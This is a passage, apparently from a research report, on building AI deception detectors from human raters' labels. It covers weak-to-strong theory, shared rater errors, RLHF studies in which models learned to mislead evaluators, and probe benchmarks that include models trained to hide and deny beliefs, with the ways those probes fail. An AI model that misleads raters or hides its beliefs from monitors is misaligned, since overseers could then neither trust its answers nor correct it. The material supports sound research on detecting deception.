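Li and Cai illustrate the result with two imaginary worlds. Each has two supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2, for an average of 5. The student can represent errors in one direction but not in the other, and its own squared error can't go below 2. The worlds differ only in the directions of the supervisors' errors.

| World | Supervisor's error | Part that the student can represent | Student's error |
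|---|---|---|---|
| Large error is filterable | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Average 5 | Average 1 | Average 3 |
| Large error is imitable | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Average 5 | Average 4 | Average 6 |

Training reduces the average error from 5 to 3 in the filterable world but raises it to 6 in the imitable world, where the developer would have done better to use the supervisors' own verdicts. Surprisingly, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student in the filterable world, because all of that supervisor's error is of a kind the student can't learn to reproduce.

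The example illustrates a general result. Li and Cai prove that the size of the supervisors' errors, even combined with how those errors overlap, is not enough to determine how well the student will do. For a single supervisor with an error of 5 and a student with a floor of 2, the student's error could be anything from 2 to 7. Developers who choose raters by accuracy alone might therefore choose the wrong ones. In a simulated group of supervisors, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with value to the student when errors pointed in all directions equally, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real supervisors, and they show that developers can't tell from unlabelled cases alone whether the student has improved.

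### Why a capable language model is a risky student

Richer features let a student represent more of the truth, which lowers its error floor, but also more of its supervisors' mistakes, so it filters out fewer of them. A student that could represent everything would have a floor of zero but inherit all of its supervisors' error. Its average error would be 5 in both of Li and Cai's worlds, compared with the limited student's 6 in the imitable world and 3 in the filterable one.

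The rating errors that matter here are the ones people share, since random mistakes cancel out and a better cut-off can correct truth bias. To learn these shared errors, a language model must be able to represent the things that mislead people, and it almost certainly can represent many of them. Confidence, fluency and a friendly tone are all features of text, and a model that writes persuasively must in some sense contain information about what persuades.

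A probe that can represent a mistake may still learn only part of it. Developers often fit probes by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Li and Cai's more general formulas cover this method. Along each independent direction in the features, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the pattern in the labels, where s measures how much the data vary in that direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose honesty and persuasiveness lie along separate directions, with s at 9 for honesty and 0.25 for persuasiveness. If λ is 1, the probe learns 90% of the honesty pattern and only 20% of the persuasiveness pattern. If the two values of s are swapped, the probe learns mostly what persuades people.

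The optimist's best answer to the human-simulator argument is probably that a detector may learn the truth from biased labels if the truth is much more prominent in the model than the bias, and if early stopping or a penalty limits training before the probe learns the bias. But the penalty also weakens what the probe learns about honesty, and the raters' labels can't be used to tell the honesty direction from the bias direction.

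The theory is exact only for squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels. It doesn't cover ordinary finetuning of a whole language model, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. But other theoretical work suggests the same thing. *Trust Functions* attributes the limits of weak supervision partly to students inheriting systematic mistakes, an effect that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trace to earlier theory. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies a framework in which brief training on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answer, however many labels it uses. Adding labels from another biased source generally doesn't solve the problem either.

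*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a remedy for biased supervision, such as medical labels that favour certain groups of patients. After the usual training, it retrains the student on the cases where the student is most confident. This could help a detector that is confident mainly when it is right. But a detector that had become a good human simulator would also be confident about answers that fool nearly everyone, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

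### Do students copy systematic mistakes?

Experiments support the argument when mistakes are easy to copy, as in the side experiment with science questions described earlier. The main experiments by Burns and colleagues give more reason for optimism, because the largest students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did. A likely reason is that a small language model's mistakes come from its limitations and don't correspond to anything prominent in a large model. But the mistakes that people share may well correspond to something prominent in a large model.

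A student can also fail where its supervisor gives little guidance. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, using models that learned to prefer harmless replies. They trained a weak model on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of replies, trained a stronger model on the weak model's labels for another 4,000 pairs, and tested both on 4,000 more. In some runs they also gave the stronger model a conflicting goal, either by rewarding it directly for leaning toward harmful replies or by adding 4,000 examples that rewarded helpfulness.

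The conflicting goal made the stronger model choose wrongly on some pairs it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these new mistakes that involved pairs the strong model "knew" and the weak one didn't. A model counted as knowing a pair if a copy trained on true labels picked the right reply with at least 75% confidence. They called this share the deception score, though it doesn't show any intention to deceive.

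Such mistakes appeared in almost all their experiments, which used models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. The share of these mistakes rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Adding an intermediate model between them only partly reduced the problem. Some of the rise may occur simply because a stronger model knows more things that the weak model doesn't, and so has more of them to get wrong.

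A developer might train a deception detector on raters' labels and also penalise it for false alarms that annoy customers. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that if the second goal conflicts with the first and makes the detector less accurate, some of the added errors could be ones the raters would never notice. The results don't suggest that training on raters' labels alone would have this effect.

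In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure without adding a conflicting goal. They split two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies into thirds: one to train a weak model, one for that model to label, and one for testing. They then trained a strong model on the weak model's labels and counted how many of its mistakes fell in the weak model's blind spots, where the strong model gave the correct reply less than a 25% chance and the weak model was unsure, giving it between 25% and 75%.

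The models learned either by supervised finetuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a separate reward model scores highly. The table gives the share of the strong model's mistakes that were both confident and in a blind spot.

| Training of the weak model | Training of the strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Finetuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
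| Finetuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Finetuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share never exceeded 4% when the strong model learned by finetuning. That is mildly encouraging for detectors, which usually learn directly from labelled examples. With reinforcement learning, the share reached 45.7%, and the worst combination differed between the two datasets. Where the strong model goes wrong therefore seems to depend on how both models were trained.

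Osooli and colleagues suggest using variation in the strong model's confidence as a warning sign, since measuring it doesn't require a fully trained reference model. The more that confidence varied, the larger the share of blind-spot mistakes, with a rank correlation of 0.929 across the eight combinations and 0.893 without the most extreme one. The correlation was weaker, at 0.595, for how closely the two models' scores moved together. Some of the stronger correlation is built into the measure, because a model that is rarely confident can't often be confidently wrong. In the combination with the 0.2% share, confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if it centred near 50%, few scores would have fallen below 25%. All eight combinations involve only Llama models, and Osooli and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

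The low figures for finetuning don't rebut the human-simulator argument, because the measure leaves out cases where both models are confidently wrong in the same way. Those are the mistakes a human simulator would learn. A detector could score close to zero on blind-spot mistakes while repeating every confident error its raters share.

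## Whether raters make the same mistakes

Suppose hundreds of raters judge two sets of a thousand AI answers, half of them deceptive, and are right 54% of the time on both. In the "scattered" set, 54% of raters judge any given answer correctly, and which raters get it wrong is random. In the "shared" set, every rater is right about the same 540 answers and wrong about the other 460.

A vote among enough raters would be right on nearly all the answers in the set where mistakes are scattered, but on only 540 in the set where mistakes are shared. A detector that learned to predict the vote would have the same accuracy. Most of the dispute about detectors is therefore about which set real ratings resemble.

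A developer without true labels can measure how often raters agree, but not how often they are right. Two raters would agree on about 50% of the scattered answers and on all of the shared ones, even though pooling can improve only the scattered answers.

### How correlation limits a crowd

Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' mistakes on the same cases, which is 0 in the scattered set and 1 in the shared set. The average of n raters is then only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

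equivalent number of independent raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The equivalent number of independent raters never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n gets. With a correlation of .05, 100 raters are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that number above 20.

The table gives the approximate accuracy of a majority vote if there is no truth bias and the share of raters who judge a case correctly varies across cases along a bell curve centred on 54%.

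| Correlation between mistakes | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| .01 | 60% | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| .05 | 59% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| .135 | 57% | 58% | 59% | 59% |

Even a correlation of .01, which would be hard to detect in a small study, caps the crowd's accuracy at 79%. The last row uses the agreement score from Chen and colleagues' interviews and gives 59%, the same as the earlier estimate for an unlimited crowd. At that level, the majority of the crowd is wrong on about 41% of cases.

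### Raters are alike, but cases are not

*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) analysed 247 samples of judges. Some judges in any experiment score well above 54%, but some would do so by luck. After correcting for luck, Bond and DePaulo found that judges' ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. The speaker's credibility mattered most, since some speakers seemed honest whether or not they were lying.

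Finding the best raters and giving them most of the work is therefore less promising. If raters' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of one percentage point, a rater two standard deviations above average would be right 56% of the time, and each of their judgments would be worth a little over two from an average rater. Measuring one rater's accuracy to within a point takes about 2,500 cases with known answers, which a developer could use to train the detector instead.

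Levine attributes a speaker's apparent honesty to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions that has little to do with actual honesty. In his account, raters do slightly better than chance because "a few transparent liars" lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, while most other people lie fairly well.

If he is right, raters could also reach 54% in another way. Suppose that 16% of liars are obvious to everyone and that raters guess about everybody else. They would be right about 58% of lies and 50% of truths, or 54% overall. Raters in this example share mistakes only by chance, but taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the majority's verdict on everyone but the obvious liars is still a guess. A stricter cut-off helps a little. If the crowd calls a statement a lie only when nearly all raters do, it catches the obvious 16% without accusing anyone honest, which raises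 accuracy to 58%. A detector trained on these verdicts could learn to catch the same 16% of lies, but it would miss the other 84%.

Experiments with only one statement per speaker can't separate the speaker's effect on accuracy from the statement's. *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) describes a study by Sarah Volz and colleagues that separated the two by using several statements from each speaker. Across more than 45,000 judgments, differences between statements explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between speakers had no clear effect. Most of the 21% (16.8 points) came from whether the statement was a lie or the truth. That leaves about four points for everything else about a statement, which is roughly equivalent to the .05 row of the table.

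This is compatible with the finding that some speakers are more credible than others. Judges who believe everything a speaker says will be right about that speaker's truths and wrong about the lies, so their average accuracy may look normal. Similarly, raters might accept most of a consistently fluent chatbot's answers, true or false, and most of their mistakes would then be believing its deceptions.

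### Votes and discussions

Four experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, described in Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, tested pooling more directly. In each experiment, hundreds of people watched ten video clips of speakers lying or telling the truth. Some judged alone, while others discussed each clip in groups of three before deciding. Individual accuracy was at most 54% in any experiment, while group accuracy reached up to 62%.

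Klein and Epley found that combining the verdicts of people who had not talked to each other didn't improve accuracy. A majority vote of three independent raters would raise accuracy only from 54% to 56%, but they also combined larger numbers of verdicts, which should have produced a clear gain if the raters' mistakes were independent. The result suggests that raters shared many of their mistakes, although ten clips are too few to measure a crowd's accuracy precisely.

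It isn't clear why discussion helped. One person may notice a contradiction that the others missed and persuade them, whereas in a vote that person would be outnumbered. Epley cautioned that the effects were small and variable. A developer trying this with chatbot answers would also have to pay three people for each label.

### Four judges and a language model

Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, compared human judges with language models on a television game show from the 1950s. In each session, three contestants claimed to be the same person, for example a champion swimmer. The host read out a sworn statement by the real one, and four judges questioned all three before voting separately. Only the impostors were allowed to lie. The contestants shared $250 for every wrong vote, so the real person also had a reason to mislead the judges and often told half-truths.

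Across 150 sessions, the judges picked the right contestant 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best model scored 39.3%, although it had only transcripts while the judges could see and hear the contestants. It used GPT-4 to check each exchange for contradictions with the sworn statement, ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths, and then to choose a contestant. Without these steps, GPT-4 scored 34.7% from the transcripts. With only 150 sessions, chance could account for the best model's six-point lead over guessing.

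The model was right in 59 sessions, and in ten of these all four judges were wrong. In one of the ten, the judges were fooled by impostors with a swimmer's tan and an athletic build, while the model chose the woman whose answers were short and incomplete but true. In another session, all four judges were right and the model was wrong, because the judges had recognised a Southern accent that the transcript didn't show.

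Hazra and Majumder report that the model succeeded more often in sessions that fooled more judges, and conclude that it found cues people had missed. The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. The average session fooled more than two of the four judges, so most of the model's successes would have fallen in such sessions anyway. If the judges' votes had been unrelated to one another and to the model's success, we would expect all four to be wrong in about seven of the 59 sessions, not far below the actual ten.

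The model also didn't learn from the judges' votes, so its successes don't show that a detector can become more accurate than the raters who label its training data. A detector trained on the votes would have received four wrong labels in the swimmer's session. Replacing the judges with several language models might not solve the problem either, since Hazra and Majumder found that the models' predictions correlated strongly with one another (.7).

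### People questioning deceptive chatbots

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game against two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One chatbot was instructed to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie about its part in an invented crime. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose which one to shut down. They chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%.

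The players were comparing two chatbots, so this result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, the same as the earlier estimate for people judging other people. The players had no training and asked only a few questions, but the match suggests that 54% is a reasonable starting point for ordinary people facing a chatbot that lies.

Accuracy varied with the story, though the differences could be due to chance (p = .14). Players were right 59.9% of the time about an offensive email, 55.4% about stolen bank passwords, and 46.7% about a villain impersonating a superhero. The villain had to keep up a false identity as well as lie about facts, which may have made the deception harder to catch.

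Players' instincts about how to question the chatbots didn't help much. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds and that an accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs, were also less accurate (52.8% against 59.5%).

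Yet the deceptive chatbot hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the player questions three times as often. A player who always chose the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. A small classifier trained on the true roles reached 75.6% accuracy using only answer length, hedges, question marks and trailing dots.

Whether players' verdicts could have taught a detector the same cues depends on why the players missed them. If they ignored hedges and counter-questions, a detector should still learn the right cues from their verdicts, because slightly more verdicts were right than wrong. If most players found a counter-question reassuring, the detector would learn to treat it as a sign of honesty. Training the same classifier on the players' verdicts could test this, but 415 verdicts with a 43% error rate provide only about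 as much information as seven verdicts known to be correct. And since each conversation had only one player, the results can't show how many other people would have made the same mistake.

### Raters who expect the model to be right

People who check an AI system's answers usually know that most of them are correct, and this can lead them into the same mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026), using two experiments in which participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

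In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. On their own they were right 55% of the time. After questioning GPT-3.5, which answered three of each person's four questions correctly, they were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers.

People were right 71% of the time overall, but that average doesn't show a developer that people were usually wrong when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when checking mattered. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases (37.5%), and in 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall figures imply that people were right about 82% of the time on the questions that the model had got right.

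Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the other experiment, people had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up, but these didn't help, and the two groups finished at 73% and 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People probably became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer, even if the conclusion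 was wrong.

A comparison group of ten people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer and 6 for those who also received its suggestions. If people's mistakes had fallen on random questions, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. A figure of only 4 suggests that people missed many of the same questions, presumably the ones GPT-4 had missed. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the model's answer seems to have made people's answers more alike without making them more accurate.

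None of the participants were looking for deception, and the models' errors were not deliberate. Raters told to look for deception may be warier, but they have little reason to mark an answer as deceptive if they wrongly believe it is true, and they would be less likely to catch a false answer from a model with a good reputation. Recchia and colleagues also cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which AI advisers argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result.

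### How training for approval selects the lies that work

The discussion so far has assumed that the mix of deceptions stays the same. But when developers train a chatbot with a reward model that predicts people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), only the deceptions that raters catch become rarer.

Suppose a chatbot tells two kinds of lie. Each rater has a 60% chance of catching a clumsy lie and a 30% chance of catching a smooth one. At first 80% of the lies are clumsy, so raters catch 54% overall. In each round of training, each kind of lie becomes rarer in proportion to how often raters catch it.

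| Rounds of training | Smooth lies, as a share of all lies | Lies caught by one rater | Lies caught by a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 51% | 70% |
| 2 | 43% | 47% | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Many | Nearly 100% | 30% | 0% |

The raters are as skilled in the last row as in the first. Their accuracy on lies falls because training has removed the lies they were good at catching. The vote's accuracy falls faster because it catches every clumsy lie and no smooth ones. Training does some good in this example, since the total number of lies falls. But the marks on the remaining lies become worse for training a detector.

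As with truth bias, a lower cut-off can correct for raters who are merely too trusting, but it can't correct for them once they believe the remaining lies at least as often as true answers.

### An experiment and its critics

In September 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF had made people worse at spotting wrong answers. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were experienced readers, and the ten who judged the programs were engineering or computer science students.

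| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts of people judging similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, people rejected about a third of the wrong reading answers. They approved more answers overall, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, people were wrong more often than right. If half of those answers were correct, the error rates on right and wrong answers would add up to 117%, above the 100% at which labels carry no information. No cut-off could then correct the labels.

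Error rates rose for most raters when they judged the trained model's work, with increases for 71% and 76% of raters on the two reading tests and 90% of those judging programs. The model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading task, raters also marked more wrong answers as certainly correct, so a developer who kept only the most confident judgments could have kept many of the worst errors.

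Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that most of each passage had been cut during training. In about 87% of the reading examples, too little remained to determine the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming task descriptions were also cut short.

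Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment based on chatbot users' preferences, with full passages and a newer model. This time training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign that it was earning rewards at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They had too little computing power to rerun the other experiments, and they didn't repeat the tests with people.

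Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also work with incomplete information, but their paper doesn't mention the cuts. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They dispute the size of the effect and the claim that it arose from standard practice.

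The human results still show how badly people can judge a model that learned to argue persuasively but had little chance to learn to be right. They are weak evidence that well-run training would produce such a model. The risk is probably greatest where raters can't check the facts. Someone who rates a chatbot's report on a software test without seeing the test log is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the passage, and can only reward the report for sounding true.

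## How well deception can be detected when the truth is known

Even perfect labels won't help a detector if deceptive and honest answers are alike in everything it can read. The 85% accuracy assumed so far for a detector trained on true labels was an invented figure. In experiments with true labels, accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, depending mostly on the kind of lie.

### Human writing

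Software trained on true labels can do much better than 54% on some collections of human text. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested several kinds of classifier on existing datasets. On one, in which people wrote both for and against their real opinions, the trained classifiers had F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8.

They suspected that such scores reflect how researchers collect the texts, so they built three new datasets in German and English. Participants argued for a given statement and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. On these texts, all the classifiers fell to about chance, and the usual verbal cues barely correlated with deception. Larger language models, including GPT-4o, did little better than small ones and tended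 to label everything truthful.

The result suggests that some classifiers with good scores have learned quirks of one dataset. It doesn't show that written lies are undetectable in general, because arguing for an assigned statement is an unusual kind of lie in which the writer has little to invent and nothing to hide.

### How researchers make a model lie

Language models are easier to study than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question under different instructions and see what it answers when it has no reason to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) created lies with known labels in two ways.

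In one method, the researchers asked the model trivia questions under a neutral prompt and kept those it answered correctly, which they took as evidence that it believed the correct answer. They then asked these questions again, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order.

The other way was to train the model to keep a secret. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it said no. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism. The team made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models and kept only the denials where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For some of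 the beliefs, they also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training.

A model trained to deny something isn't necessarily lying when it does. It might repeat the denial as a reflex or come to believe it. In a survey of seven families of earlier model organisms, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a detector that found no lies in such a model could have been right. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is also a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method already catches.

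Labels that follow from how a dataset was built can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one dataset in which models seem to give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. Its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The researchers suspect that around a third of the underlying exam questions have faulty answer keys.

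### How a detector reads or questions a model

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, h, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. The simplest probe turns the list from one layer into a probability:

chance of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. A widely used recipe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trains the probe on pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

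1. Collect simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert each statement as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations for every token except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.
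4. Fit the weights to predict which instruction the model received.
5. Score a new answer by averaging over its tokens.

To turn scores into verdicts, researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Other detectors work by asking the model questions. For their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked it which country a city is in, then asked "did you lie in the last message?", and trained a probe on the activations at its yes or no. Because the model confesses to some lies and denies others, the probe can't identify lies just from which word the model answered.

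An older method, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, gives the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. A classifier then looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans toward yes or no on each question. This requires the model's probabilities but not its activations.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues tested these detectors on instructed lies by 31 models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detection worked better on more capable models. They also tested lies they had trained models to tell, and detection was much worse on those.

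| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained lies | AUROC, instructed → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs for instructed lies correspond to about 79% to 85% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths. The invented ceiling of 85% was therefore roughly right for instructed lies. For trained lies, the range is only 59% to 68%. With a ceiling of 68%, a detector that learned from raters and recovered a quarter of the gap would be less than 58% accurate.

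Part of the failure on trained lies comes from the threshold. The instruction-pair probe's verdicts were hardly better than guessing, but it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75. The threshold also affected an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play dataset with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

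The probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt instead of training it into the model, the instruction-pair probe was still at chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie either way. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training had made the lie harder for it to detect.

A language model that read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that could be identified from the reasoning, so this method had an advantage it might not have elsewhere.

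### Detectors that fail on a new kind of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). Probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes trained on other kinds of lies with probes trained on part of the same dataset. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for Mistral Small, using the deeper of two layers.

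| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the first probe ranked honest answers above lies most of the time. More complicated probes didn't reliably help.

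The very high scores in the second column may partly reflect shortcuts, which a probe can learn when it is trained and tested on one dataset. Al Zami and colleagues found one in the last dataset, where nearly all the lies are statements like "I do not know the answer" but few of the honest answers are. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any probe. In the gender dataset, the lies and the honest answers are about different topics, which may also help explain the perfect score.

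Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should stop looking for a universal detector. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than anything else. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

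- The standard honest-or-deceptive instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689.
- The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721.
- Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797.

The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated, because the best of many probes owes part of its score to luck. When Natarajan and colleagues instead generated a test set for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but less than 0.797 suggests. Probes trained on the same dataset as the test did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

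A developer who hires raters faces a similar choice. It can have them label its own chatbot's answers, which involve the kind of lies it cares about, or it can use examples deliberately made to be honest or deceptive. The labels on those examples are more accurate, but the lies may be of the wrong kind.

### Correct labels can teach the wrong concept

These probes were trained on mostly correct labels, yet many of them learned to detect something other than lying. As with Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, the training data may not contain the cases that would separate lying from whatever usually comes with it.

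A model that lies because it was told to is both saying something false and following an instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that separate such concepts. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that detects falsehood should flag "[11]", while one that detects disobedience will flag "(13)".

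They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary one, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing the two prompts. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

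| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is as simple as the others. Its training data include true and false statements, as well as questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. On those questions, the true answer goes against the instructions and is unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

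The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confusion. The result for characters is more informative, although other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of this kind but scored only 0.171 on characters with the same prompt. It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as lying because the model contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant.

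*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe that scores below chance may be tracking the wrong thing, even though the model still represents the truth. If a probe's training cases all come from a model that complies with its instructions, the labels can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one. When the model is told to deceive, those two answers are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.37 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.63 for the prescribed answer. On one prompt, two probes that were both perfect on held-out compliant cases scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials.

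### A larger and more varied training set

Another remedy is to train on far more kinds of lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a lie, from 28 sources. Each lie contradicts either a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a software tool. The labels therefore don't depend on which model produced the text. About 0.74% of the labels were wrong when checked against Claude Fable 5's verdicts.

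Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply can be true or false whether the first answer was honest or dishonest. Because the data include all four combinations, a probe can't identify a lie in the final reply just by detecting a dishonest first answer.

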